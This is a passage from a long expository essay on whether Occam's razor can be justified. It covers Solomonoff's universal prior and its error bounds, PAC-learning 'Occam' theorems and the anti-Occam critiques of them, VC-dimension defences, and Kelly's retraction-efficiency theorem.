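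One can list these semimeasures by taking every program in turn, including those that never give an answer, and treating its output as proposed lower bounds on probabilities. All bounds start at zero, and the listing program accepts each proposed increase only as far as the rules for a semimeasure allow. If a program describes a genuine semimeasure, its bounds still converge to that semimeasure. If a program runs forever without an answer, its bounds stay at zero, which is also a semimeasure. The listing program therefore doesn't need to identify the broken programs. Solomonoff's 2008 paper *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* uses the same approach for functions from questions to answers. He would like to sum over the functions that always give an answer, but no program can list them, so he sums over the larger class that includes functions that sometimes give none.

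Multiplying the current lower bounds by their weights and adding them up gives a lower bound for the mixture over the list, so the mixture is lower semicomputable too. It therefore belongs to the class it averages over, and it dominates every other member. Hutter explains that it also equals M up to a constant factor, so choosing a program by coin tosses and averaging over Levin's list are interchangeable. Solomonoff's 1964 paper had tentatively suggested combining all computable conditional probabilities. Gács and Vitányi regard Levin's theorem as vindicating that suggestion, although Levin developed his framework to study complexity and randomness.

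Putnam's construction no longer produces a contradiction. To generate a sequence that defeats M, a program would have to determine, at least roughly, whether M gives the next bit more than an even chance of being a 1. But it can compute only lower bounds for M(x0) and M(x1), and either bound may still rise by an unknown amount. The program can therefore never determine which bit is less probable, so the sequence that defeats M exists but is not computable.

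Hutter examined how far Levin's choice of class can be varied. He took seven classes of measures and semimeasures at several levels of computability and asked, for all 49 pairings, whether one class has a member that dominates every member of the other. No semimeasure that a program can calculate to any desired precision dominates all computable measures. In the broader class of semimeasures that a program can approximate with estimates that rise or fall, no member dominates all the others. Levin's class lies between these two and has a member that dominates the rest.

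Hutter adds that it does not matter for prediction whether a mixture belongs to its own class, since dominance requires only positive weights. With Levin's class, a program can also approximate the mixture from below. The weights must then be lower semicomputable as well as positive, but they need not favour short descriptions. For example, a mixture that gives weight 1/2 to the first semimeasure on the list, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on dominates the whole class, even though the millionth gets only 2^(−1,000,000). A mixture with weights based on the shortest description of each semimeasure's position also dominates the class, but it would give the millionth around 2^(−30), up to a constant factor, because a million has a short description.

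### The missing probability

Suppose we change the small machine so that the input 11 makes it print a single 1 and then compute forever without printing anything more. M(1) is now 3/4, with 1/4 each from the copying program, the program for endless 1s and the new program. But M(11) is 3/8 and M(10) is 1/8, which add up to only 1/2, because the new program adds 1/4 to M(1) and nothing to M(11) or M(10).

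One can read this missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends at this point. After a 1, the machine's distribution gives 1/2 to another 1, 1/6 to a 0 and 1/3 to no further output. Hutter points out that the last case includes both programs that halt after printing x and programs that run forever without printing anything more. No general procedure can distinguish the two.

This is a sensible prediction if the data might stop, but a predictor who knows that another bit is coming would rather divide the 1/3 between the two possible bits. Gács and Vitányi report that Solomonoff welcomed Levin's formalism except for this feature, and argued about it at length with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay. He preferred to rescale the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, which here gives 3/4 and 1/4. The rescaled prior is no longer lower semicomputable, though a program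 can still approximate it with estimates that can rise or fall. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a sequence, because it divides by numbers no greater than 1. The convergence theorem holds for both versions, but Solomonoff concludes in the 2008 paper that the rescaled prior has a smaller error bound and can converge much faster.

### The theorem and its proof

Let a computable measure μ generate the bits. Before each bit, take M's probability for a 1 and subtract μ's, do the same for a 0, square both differences and add them. The theorem bounds the expected total of these squared errors over the whole infinite sequence:

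Expected total squared error ≤ ln(1/w) = K(μ) ln 2,

where w = 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. This is exact for a mixture with those weights. For M defined by coin tosses, there is a further constant that depends on the universal machine.

μ can be any mixture of pattern and chance that a program can describe. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence with the binary digits of π in its even places and random bits in its odd places. M's probability for a 1 approaches one half in the odd places, and approaches 1 or 0 in the even places, according to the digit of π.

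The proof starts from dominance. For every sequence x, M(x) is at least w times μ(x), so

ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ ln(1/w).

The right-hand side does not mention the length of x, which is why the final bound holds for sequences of any length.

The next step uses only the rules of probability. The probability of a sequence is the product of the conditional probabilities of its bits, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term per bit. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability for the bit that arrived to M's. Averaged over the next bit under μ, it becomes the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the two predictions, which is the expected extra log loss at that step from using M instead of μ. The expected divergences over any number of steps add up to at most ln(1/w). No divergence is negative, so the same bound holds for their total over the infinite sequence.

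The divergence at each step is at least as large as the squared error. To see this, suppose μ gives a 1 the probability p, and the predictor gives it q. When q = p, both quantities are zero. As q moves away from p, the divergence changes at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) and the squared error at the rate 4(q − p). Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the divergence grows at least as fast in either direction. For example, if p is 3/4 and q is 1/2, the divergence is 0.131 and the squared error is 0.125. The inequality still holds when M's probabilities add up to less than 1, because lowering either of them raises the divergence by more than it raises the squared error. The expected squared errors therefore also add up to at most ln(1/w).

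Description length enters the proof only at this step, where substituting 2^(−K(μ)) for w turns ln(1/w) into K(μ) ln 2. Any other positive weight leaves the earlier steps unchanged and still gives a finite bound. Gács and Vitányi note that the proof relies only on dominance, so it extends to every countable family of measures. Because the total expected error is finite, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

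### A hypothesis of 100 bits

If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the expected total squared error is at most 100 × 0.693, or about 69, however long the sequence is. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, written in the 1980s, Solomonoff (2013) counts only the error in the probability of a 1, which halves the bound to about 35. When both symbols are counted, each normalised prediction in which M's probability for a 1 is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most 3,466.

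Solomonoff contrasts his constant bound with conventional statistics, where the total error grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of observations. This difference matters only for very long sequences. For a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the expected squared errors in Laplace's rule's probability of heads add up to only about 2.8 after a million tosses. They would take more than 10^60 tosses to reach 35, the universal predictor's upper bound for a 100-bit hypothesis. The universal predictor may do much better than its bound, but the bound doesn't show that it beats Laplace's rule on any sequence that a person could observe. Solomonoff attributes the difference to the finite description of the true measure, whereas statistical models usually have parameters with infinitely many digits. Any mixture that gives positive weight to "65% heads" also has a constant bound.

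In the 2008 paper, Solomonoff considers a system that answers many algebra questions, until its errors are small, and then suddenly gets questions about linguistics. It would be absurd to expect the errors to stay small, and the theorem allows new ones. A process that answers questions in both subjects has a longer description than one that answers only algebra questions, so K(μ) is larger and the error bound is higher. Solomonoff thinks it unsurprising that a more complex source requires more data. The simplicity prior's main contribution to the theorem is a bound that is small for sources with short descriptions and increases with description length.

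Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, makes a larger claim for Solomonoff's predictor. He argues from its bounds and its Pareto optimality that sequence prediction has a universally optimal solution. Pareto optimality means that no other predictor does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. For expected log loss over a class of measures, this too follows from positive weights alone. The mixture has the lowest possible average loss, weighted by the prior. A predictor that did at least as well under every hypothesis and better under one would have a lower average, which is impossible. The same argument applies to a mixture that gives its largest weights to long, contrived programs.

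### What the bound leaves open

The theorem doesn't give a number of observations after which the errors stay small. Solomonoff inferred from the finite total that the individual errors must fall faster than 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Gács and Vitányi accept this only if the expected errors decline smoothly, and Hutter rejects the inference because they may not. For example, the squared error could be 1/k² at each step 2^k (steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) and zero at all other steps. The total would be below 1.65, but at step 1,048,576 (2^20) the squared error would be 1/400, thousands of times larger than 1/n.

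A person using the predictor can't work out how much error remains, either, because the bound depends on K(μ) and μ is unknown.

Predictions with small absolute errors can also have large relative errors for rare events. Hutter gives an example with two hypotheses. The true one gives a 1 at step t a probability of 1/(2t³), and the false one gives it 1/(2t²). If only 0s arrive, the evidence never rules out the false hypothesis, because both give 0s a probability close to 1. The mixture's probability of a 1 and the true probability both go to zero, so the squared error vanishes, but the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true one grows in proportion to t.

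Convergence "with probability 1" also allows exceptions. For example, a mixture might contain two coins, one with a 25% chance of a 1 and one with a 50% chance. If a sequence has about 37% 1s, arranged so that neither coin ever fits much better than the other, the mixture keeps substantial weight on both and its predictions never converge to either coin's. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each coin would produce such a sequence with probability zero. Yet the sequence looks typical of both coins by one definition, because the mixture never gives it more than a constant factor times the probability that either coin gives it. Hutter proved that such exceptions exist when the class of coins has a gap between two biases, and that they disappear when the biases are dense, as the fractions between 0 and 1 are. He concluded that dominance alone can't settle whether M converges on every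 sequence that passes the corresponding test of randomness. In his examples, convergence on these sequences depends on which hypotheses the class contains, not on a preference for simple ones.

If the true measure is outside the class, the proof fails at its first line, because there may be no positive w for which M(x) is always at least w times μ(x). The total error then has no general bound. On the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against the rescaled prior, each bit adds at least 1/2 to the total squared error, so the total passes 69 by the 139th bit and grows without limit.

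## From 1987: Whether guarantees from limited data depend on short rules or on few rules

Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error over an infinite sequence, but it doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the 1980s, computer scientists proved guarantees that do. One group named its result after Occam's razor because it applies to learners that find short rules. But the proof works by counting rules, so a set of long rules requires no more examples than an equally large set of short ones.

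### Learning from a fixed number of examples

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this model, a learner receives examples, each consisting of an input, such as an email, and its correct yes-or-no label, such as "spam" or "not spam". It then outputs a rule that labels every possible input. The inputs are independent draws from one probability distribution, which the learner doesn't know. The error of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same distribution.

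The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule has an error of at most ε. "Probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unrepresentative set of examples, and "approximately" refers to ε. The same number of examples must be enough for every distribution. Valiant also required the learner to be efficient, so its running time can't grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Solomonoff's theorem does not require independent draws, so it covers his example of a questioner who switches from algebra to linguistics. The PAC model does require them, which excludes this case but makes it possible to calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

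### Counting the rules that could mislead

Suppose a learner has a list of N rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that agrees with all m of its examples. It can pick a rule with an error above ε only if such a rule agrees with every example. The probability that such a rule agrees with one random example is less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples it is less than (1 − ε)^m. A rule with an error above 5% therefore has less than a 0.6% chance of agreeing with 100 examples. But if the list contains a million such rules, thousands of them could agree with all 100 by luck.

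The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. The chance that any bad rule on the list fits all the examples is therefore at most

N(1 − ε)^m.

Kearns and Vazirani (1994) prove the guarantee this way in a textbook chapter called *Occam's Razor*. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), the bound is at most δ once m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. For 2^20 rules, 5% error and 99% confidence, this gives (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, or 370 examples. Using 0.95^m directly gives 361. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples, because the number required depends on the logarithm of N.

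This calculation does not use the length of the rules. Suppose each email has 20 yes-or-no features, and a rule marks it as spam if it meets a list of conditions, such as "has an attachment and comes from a known sender". Each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^20 such rules, about 3.5 billion, and the formula gives 532 examples. Only 801 of the rules mention two features or fewer, and a learner that considers only those needs 226 examples. The longest rules mention all 20 features. There are 2^20 of them, and a learner that considers only those needs 370 examples, also fewer than 532. If it considered only 801 of the longest rules, it would need 226, the same as with the short ones.

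### The "Occam's razor" theorem

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved in *Occam's razor* that a learner succeeds in Valiant's sense if it can always efficiently find a nearly shortest rule that fits its examples. Fewer than 2^(L+1) bit strings are at most L bits long, so a learner that outputs only rules of up to L bits has a limited number of rules to choose from.

"Occam's Razor" didn't require the shortest rule, because for some kinds of rule, finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do so efficiently in every case. The paper's "Occam algorithm" may output a much longer rule. If the correct rule is s bits long and the learner sees m examples, the output may have up to s^c × m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but below 1. For example, suppose the correct rule has 20 bits and the learner may output rules of up to 20 × √m bits. About 77,000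 examples are enough to be 99% confident that the output's error rate is at most 5%, but the output can then be about 5,500 bits long.

The length of the learner's rule must grow more slowly than the number of examples, m. If the learner could use all 2^m rules of m bits, the bound on the probability of choosing a rule with more than 5% error would be 2^m × 0.95^m = 1.9^m, which increases with more data. Kearns and Vazirani describe a rule that stores every example in a table and answers "no" to everything else. It fits any data, but there is no reason to expect it to predict anything. A rule much shorter than the list of labels has compressed them, and there are so few rules that short that one is unlikely to fit the labels by luck.

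### Weights in place of a count

The union bound doesn't require treating all rules equally. Give each rule a prior weight w, with weights that sum to at most 1, and let it use up a share w of the permitted failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m examples has an error of at most

(ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ))/m.

Equal weights of 1/N give back the earlier formula. Unequal weights extend the guarantee to infinite lists, with a different number of examples for each rule. At 99% confidence, the figures are:

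| Prior weight of the rule | Examples needed for an error of at most 5% | Largest possible error after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 231 | 1.2% |
| 2^(−20) | 370 | 1.9% |
| 2^(−100) | 1,479 | 7.4% |
| 2^(−1,000) | 13,956 | 69.8% |

The same quantity, the negative logarithm of the prior weight, limits a mixture's regret. Grünwald's *Lucky Ockham* shows that this quantity also appears in guarantees for learners with no perfect rule available and for other ways of scoring predictions.

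If an L-bit rule gets the weight 2^(−L), shorter rules need fewer examples, but this doesn't prove Occam's razor, because the derivation works for any weights that sum to at most 1. In his 2025 sequel to *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg cites a standard textbook in which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David present the bound as a justification of the razor and then conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

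The learner must still fix the weights before seeing the examples. Otherwise someone could look at the data, write down a rule that fits and give it a weight of 1. The formula would then guarantee an error of at most 5% after only 93 examples, even if the rule were just a table of those examples.

### Long rules that are scarce

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the guarantees in these proofs depend only on short rules being few, not on their being short. He imagines numbering all possible rules and keeping only those with numbers of the form p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples. For p = 3, the rule's number is over 7 trillion. For p = 7, it takes about 2.3 million bits to write out. Most of these rules come from very long programs, but there are few of them. With 161 examples there are 37 such primes,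 and 37 × 0.95^161 is just under 1%. If one of these rules fits all 161 examples, it has the same guarantee as a short rule from an equally small set.

Judea Pearl had made the same point in 1978, nine years before the theorem of Blumer and colleagues. He observed that his results linking simplicity to credibility would be identical for any other set with the same number of hypotheses. Requiring rules to be short keeps their number small, but a set of long rules can be just as small.

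A defender of simplicity can answer that Shalizi's rules are in fact simple. In the mailing-list discussion *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*, Leuenberger (2024) asked Ming Li, co-author of the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, about a similar argument. Li replied that if a method favours a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity must be low because they are few. This is correct for Shalizi's example, since "the rule with number p^(p^p), for p = 7" is a short description, and a short (though impractically slow) program could find the rule and run it.

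Li's answer doesn't cover every small set of rules. With 20 features there are 2^20 possible inputs. Suppose someone makes 2^20 rules, tossing a coin to choose each rule's label for each input. Almost certainly, none of these rules has a description much shorter than a million bits, yet 370 examples are still enough if the correct rule is among them. Li could reply that the rules are simple because anyone who has the list can pick one out with 20 bits. But then "simple" means only "on the list that we chose in advance", and every prior makes its favoured hypotheses simple in that sense.

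### Herrmann's anti-Occam algorithm

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, turned the point about scarcity into a theorem. An Occam algorithm searches a limited number of the simplest rules. Herrmann proved that an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which searches the same number of the most complex rules, needs no more examples. He argued that if the original theorem justified a preference for simple rules, his own would justify a preference for complex ones, and he concluded that neither theorem justifies a preference. In his view, learning is possible when the set of candidates is small enough and certain to contain an approximately correct rule. The second condition holds for an arbitrary small set only if the rules in the whole class are similar enough that some member of the set will always be close to the truth. Herrmann thinks the guarantee depends mostly on this unstated assumption.

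Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, object that there may be no most complex rules to choose. A rule can have infinitely many descriptions, since one can always lengthen a program by adding instructions that do nothing. Using only each rule's shortest description would solve this, but finding that description can be NP-hard. The objection is sound, but Herrmann's conclusion needs only a small set of rules chosen without regard to simplicity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that the flaw does not refute his general argument. Shalizi, in a later comment on their paper, considers it unfair to call the anti-Occam algorithm ill-defined, since an Occam algorithm also depends on how one represents the rules.

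Their objection to the similarity assumption is stronger. An Occam algorithm's length limit is never below the length of the correct rule, so it can't exclude that rule, and the theorem needs no assumption about similarity. An anti-Occam algorithm may exclude the correct rule. Suppose the correct rule for spam is "has an attachment and comes from a known sender", and all combinations of the 20 features are equally common. A quarter of all emails are then spam. The longest rules specify all 20 features, so each marks only one combination as spam and is wrong nearly a quarter of the time. After a few dozen examples, it is very unlikely that any of them will still fit.

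A learner who knows nothing about the correct rule can start with a low limit on length and raise it until some rule fits. This is possible because length can't go below zero and only finitely many rules lie under each limit. Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard this as the practical value of simplicity. Starting from the most complex rules is much worse if the correct one is short. For example, there are 2^(2^20) ways to label the combinations of 20 features, and a set that contains nearly all of these labelings requires about 14.5 million examples, although there are only about a million different inputs.

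But the same procedure works with any list. A learner could put the rules in a scrambled order and consider the first two, then the first four, and so on. It would eventually reach the correct rule, and the weighted bound would give a guarantee that depends on that rule's position. Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that any other discrete measure with a lowest value could replace length. Their argument therefore supports having an order with a beginning, which every prior over an infinite list provides, but gives no reason to order by length except that a computer can easily list short descriptions first.

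### From learning to compression

Herrmann also remarked that it would be more interesting to prove the converse, that whatever is learnable has an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial version in 1990, for classes in which adding a list of exceptions to any rule gives another rule in the class. In their proof, the length of the output depended on the desired confidence. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed this limitation in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

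A successful learner can compress the labels in its data by storing its rule and a list of the examples the rule gets wrong. Suppose a rule mislabels 100 of 10,000 examples. With 20 binary features, identifying each exception takes 20 bits, so the exceptions take 2,000 bits. If the rule is short, the rule and exceptions together take far fewer than the 10,000 bits needed to list every label.

This construction connects learning with short descriptions, but the learner can find its rule by any method, and the compression comes afterwards. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore conclude that the result makes Occam algorithms widely available but doesn't show that they are better than other learners. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem of Blumer and colleagues gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

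### Simple classes

Counting rules fails when there are infinitely many and none is favored over the others. An example is the class of rules "yes if the temperature is at least t", with one rule for every real number t. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed how to handle such classes by counting the different ways their rules can label a given set of inputs. Ten different temperatures have 1,024 possible labellings, but the threshold rules produce only 11 of them, because every "yes" must be above every "no".

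A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules produce every possible labelling of that set. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. The threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single temperature either way, but they can't label the lower of two temperatures "yes" and the higher one "no".

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected VC dimension with PAC learning in 1989. By their bound, 1,284 examples are enough to learn a class of VC dimension 1 with 5% error and 99% confidence, even if the class is infinite. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, there are sets of examples of every size that the class can fit however they are labelled, so a good fit to part of such a set is no evidence about the rest.

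Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, uses this result to defend a version of the razor. He measures a class's simplicity by its VC dimension, because that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the individual rules. Simpler classes have better guarantees, so someone who wants a good guarantee has a reason to express their assumptions as a simple class.

Preferring a low VC dimension differs from preferring short rules. The longest spam rules, which mention all 20 features, form a class of VC dimension 1, because no rule in it answers "yes" to two different inputs. The rules that mention at most two features have a higher VC dimension. Suppose one email has an attachment and an unknown sender, and another has no attachment and a known sender. Requiring an attachment selects the first email, requiring a known sender selects the second, requiring both selects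 neither, and requiring nothing selects both, so the short rules shatter a set of two. A brief formula can even define a class of infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg's example is the class of sine curves with one adjustable number, the frequency, which can separate suitably chosen sets of points of any size in every possible way.

His defence also depends on the class containing a good rule. If no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee is only that the learner will probably find one nearly as good as the best in the class. The class of longest spam rules has an excellent guarantee, but its best rule may still be wrong about a quarter of the time. A class with a single rule has VC dimension 0, and the learner is certain to find the best rule in it without any data. Sterkenburg therefore recommends a simple class only as far as prior knowledge allows. The theory can't supply that knowledge,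 since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a class that is good in every situation.

### How much a preference can cost

Prior knowledge is often too weak to justify a small class. For this case, Sterkenburg's sequel considers structural risk minimization, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974. The learner arranges many classes in a sequence, gives each a weight, and picks the rule with the lowest sum of observed error and a penalty for its class. The penalty is higher for classes with a larger VC dimension or a smaller weight.

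One objection is that this helps only if the world suits the chosen sequence. Sterkenburg discusses a comparison by Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues, who took one simple and one complex class and derived bounds for learning with and without the penalty. The penalty improved the bound when the truth lay in the simple class and worsened it when the truth lay in the complex one. Sterkenburg replies that a learner must trade some fit for simplicity to get the guarantees at all, so the preference need not express a belief that the truth is simple.

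Grünwald gives another reason to prefer some rules over others, which he calls luckiness. A learner that weights 2^20 rules equally needs 370 examples. If it instead divides half of the total weight among 1,024 favourite rules and the other half among the rest, it needs 245 examples when the correct rule is a favourite and 384 when it isn't. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, and the learner doesn't have to believe that the favourites are likely to be true. But the figures are the same for any 1,024 favourites, including the longest rules.

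A learner can give the curve y = x² more weight than the line y = 3x + 1, but it has less freedom with whole classes. Grünwald points out that if a prior makes the set of all second-degree polynomials simpler than the set of all first-degree ones, another prior does better throughout. The second-degree set has an extra coefficient, so its weight must cover more possibilities.

This kind of simplicity can't explain the success of a universal prior. The class of all computable rules includes a lookup table for every labelling of every finite set of inputs, so its VC dimension is infinite, and no single number of examples is enough for the whole class, whatever the prior. The weighted bound still applies, but the number of examples depends on the weight of the correct rule. As with the regret bound, shuffling the weights 2^(−K) among the rules would raise that number for some rules and lower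 it for others, but keep it finite for every rule.

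## From the 2000s: Kelly's argument that simplicity makes convergence more direct

Shuffling the weights of a prior changes how much data learning may take, but it doesn't stop the learner from converging. Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded that convergence is too weak a goal to justify preferring simplicity or anything else. In the early 2000s he proposed the stricter goal of converging to the true theory with the fewest changes of conclusion along the way. He proved that, for a certain kind of problem, the methods that achieve this are those that choose the simplest theory and keep it until the data refute it. Simplicity in his sense is unrelated to program length.

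### What convergence allows

Kelly studies how to choose a theory rather than how to predict the next observation. A method converges if, whichever theory is true, it eventually settles on that theory for good. In the 1960s the philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that this puts no limit on what the method does in the meantime. It could select an absurdly complicated theory for the first billion observations and still converge. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, accepts that a bias towards simplicity doesn't prevent convergence, but the same is true of almost any other bias. He compares crediting the bias with the eventual success to praising a flat tyre for getting you to work because you can repair it.

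He also thinks we can't expect simplicity to point directly at the truth. Occam's razor favors the simpler theory whether the truth is simple or complex, so we can't use it to learn which it is, just as we can't use a stuck thermometer to learn the temperature.

Kelly sorts the textbook defences of the razor into wishful, circular and irrelevant ones. The wishful defences appeal to the virtues of simple theories, which are easier to test and explain more with less. But a complex truth would lack these virtues, and wanting them is no reason to think the truth is simple.

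Kelly counts the argument from overfitting among the irrelevant defences. A model with many adjustable parameters tends to follow the noise in a small sample, so a simpler model often predicts better. Even someone who knows that a 20-parameter theory is true, but has only 30 data points, might predict better with a false three-parameter theory. The argument therefore concerns accurate estimates, not true theories. Kelly puts the "Occam's razor" theorem for PAC learning in the same group, because a small set of very long rules would do just as well.

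Someone who only wants predictions may find overfitting relevant. Kelly answers that a false theory can predict well until somebody intervenes. For example, a barometer reading helps forecast a storm, but moving the needle by hand won't prevent one.

### The Bayesian defence

The circular defences are Bayesian. The crudest gives simple theories a high prior probability, but the same move could support any other preference equally well. A subtler version gives each theory the same prior. Suppose theory S can be true in only one way and theory C in ten, and each has a prior of 1/2. With no reason to favour any version of C, we give each version 1/20. If the data then rule out all but one version of C, and that version fits exactly as well as S, S is ten times as probable as the remaining version. Defenders add that it would be a miracle if C were true in precisely the way that matches S.

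Theories that deal in probabilities behave similarly. A flexible theory can accommodate almost any result, but it gains less support from each one. The theory that a coin is fair concentrates its probability on numbers of heads near 50 in 100 tosses. The more flexible theory that the coin has some bias, with all biases equally likely, spreads its probability evenly over the 101 possible numbers of heads. If exactly 50 heads come up, the evidence favours the fair coin by 8 to 1, because the first theory gave that result a probability of about 8% and the second about 1%. If 70 heads come up, the evidence favours the flexible theory by more than 400 to 1.

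*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* sets out a modern form of this defence, citing earlier work by the philosopher Leah Henderson and the machine-learning researchers Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani. The prior has two levels. The top level contains theories about what the basic objects are, such as "the Earth is at the centre and everything else moves in circles". The lower level contains specific hypotheses that fill in each theory's details, such as the size of each orbit. Each theory gets an equal share of the prior probability, which is divided among its hypotheses, so a hypothesis gets less if its theory has many adjustable details. The essay favours this prior over Solomonoff's because it measures the simplicity of a theory's claims about the world rather than the length of its code.

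Kelly replies that treating possibilities equally at one level means treating them unequally at another. S and the ten versions of C make eleven possibilities. If each gets 1/11, S and the surviving version of C end up equally probable, and the advantage of simplicity disappears. In their slides *A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity*, Kelly and Genin trace the supposed miracle to the reasoner's own prior. The surviving version of C predicted the data as well as S did, and it ended up less probable only because it started with a tenth of S's probability.

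In the essay on hierarchical priors, the author concedes that it is unclear what counts as a top-level theory. Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. The author guesses that any reasonable division would still constrain our conclusions a good deal. When a commenter pointed out that Solomonoff's prior also rests on equal treatment, the author answered that it depends on an arbitrary programming language, whereas physics might supply a natural division, perhaps by the positions and momenta of particles. This would answer Kelly only if each problem had one natural division, which nobody has shown. The coin example is less vulnerable to his objection because it compares two whole theories, but someone still has to decide that those theories should start with equal probability.

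### Counting particles

Kelly had already derived Occam's razor from efficiency, but he says that getting lost on a trip to Niagara Falls and asking for directions led him to a simpler and more general argument. A resident of a small town can send every lost driver to the same motorway entrance without knowing where any of them live. A driver who ignores the advice may still get home, but probably after an extra U-turn. The advice helps even though it contains no information about the destination, and Kelly argues that the razor helps in the same way.

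His main example is a machine that emits particles at irregular intervals. It will emit only finitely many, but there is no limit on their number or on the wait for the next one. The question is how many there will be in total. The simplest method is to answer with the number seen so far. If there are n particles, this method starts at zero and changes its answer at most n times.

No method that is sure to converge can guarantee fewer than n reversals. Suppose an opponent decides when the particles appear. The opponent releases none until the method answers "zero", which it must eventually do, or it would never find the truth if no particles came. The opponent then releases one particle, waits for the answer "one", and continues in this way up to n. By then the method has made n reversals.

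Suppose two particles have appeared, and an investigator who is tired of revising the answer guesses "three". The table shows the number of reversals from that moment on.

| What happens | Counting method | Method that guesses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The second particle has just appeared | "Two" | "Three" |
| A long time passes with no particle | "Two" | "Two" (1 reversal) |
| The third particle appears | "Three" (1 reversal) | "Three" (2 reversals) |
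| The fourth particle appears | "Four" (2 reversals) | "Four" (3 reversals) |

If the guess is lucky and the third particle appears the next day, the guesser has made no reversals and the counting method has made one. But the guesser can't keep answering "three" forever, because there may be only two particles. The opponent can therefore wait until the guesser switches to "two" and only then release the third.

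The argument depends on the fact that a world with many kinds of particle can look for a while like a world with few, but later evidence can't undo the observation of a particle. A forum post about the theorem, *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, describes a universe with 256 kinds of particle that looks like one with 254 because two kinds appear only at very high energies. If the universe had only 254 kinds, those two would never appear at any energy.

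Kelly compares methods only from the present onward, so avoiding a reversal earlier doesn't excuse a violation now. Suppose an investigator says "two", sleeps through the third particle and wakes up when the fourth appears. Sleeping avoided one reversal, so the investigator could guess "five" and still do no worse over the whole history than someone who stayed awake. But the guess is still inefficient from the present onward.

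### The theorem and its definitions

In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, Kelly (2007) replaces particles with "effects", which never appear if they aren't real but may take arbitrarily long to appear if they are. For example, measurements that fit a constant within their margins of error also fit a line with a slight enough slope. If the line is true, an effect will eventually appear, when the measurements are precise enough to rule out the constant. A further effect may then rule out the line in favor of a curve. The problem is to find which effects are real, assuming that only finitely many are. Without that assumption, no method could be sure of converging.

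A method may answer with a set of effects or decline to answer. The theorem uses these definitions:

- A method obeys Occam's razor if, whenever it answers, it names exactly the effects seen so far.
- A method is stalwart if, once it has given that answer, it keeps it until a new effect appears.
- The complexity of a possible world, given the data so far, is the number of effects still to come.
- The costs of a method are the number of false answers it gives, the number of answers it retracts and the time of each retraction.
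- A method is efficient if, at every level of complexity, its worst-case costs are no higher than those of any other convergent method that has given the same answers up to now.

Kelly proves that a convergent method is efficient from now on exactly when it is stalwart and obeys Occam's razor from now on. Any other convergent method will at some stage do worse in the worst case than an available alternative, at every level of complexity that is still possible. In the particle example, if n particles are still to come, the counting method makes at most n further reversals, while an opponent can force the guesser to make n + 1.

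Kelly compares methods separately at each level because the worst case over all possible worlds together is unlimited for every method, which would make comparison impossible. He borrows this approach from computer science, where people compare algorithms' running times separately for each input length.

Kelly also offers a general definition of simplicity, because a critic could object that counting effects builds the desired notion into the problem. It measures the complexity of an answer by the longest chain of answers, ending with that one, through which an opponent could force every convergent method. This measure doesn't depend on how anyone codes the data. The usual test is Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green if first observed before some date and blue if first observed later. A run of green emeralds is uniform when described as green, but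 in Goodman's vocabulary it changes from grue to not grue at that date. Recoding the observations in this way can change the length of the shortest program that generates them, but not the number of reversals an opponent can force.

However, simplicity depends on the question. If we ask only whether one particular law is true, that law is the simple answer until evidence refutes it, even if the law is intricate. Kelly sees this as an advantage because he thinks simplicity should reflect the difficulty of the problem.

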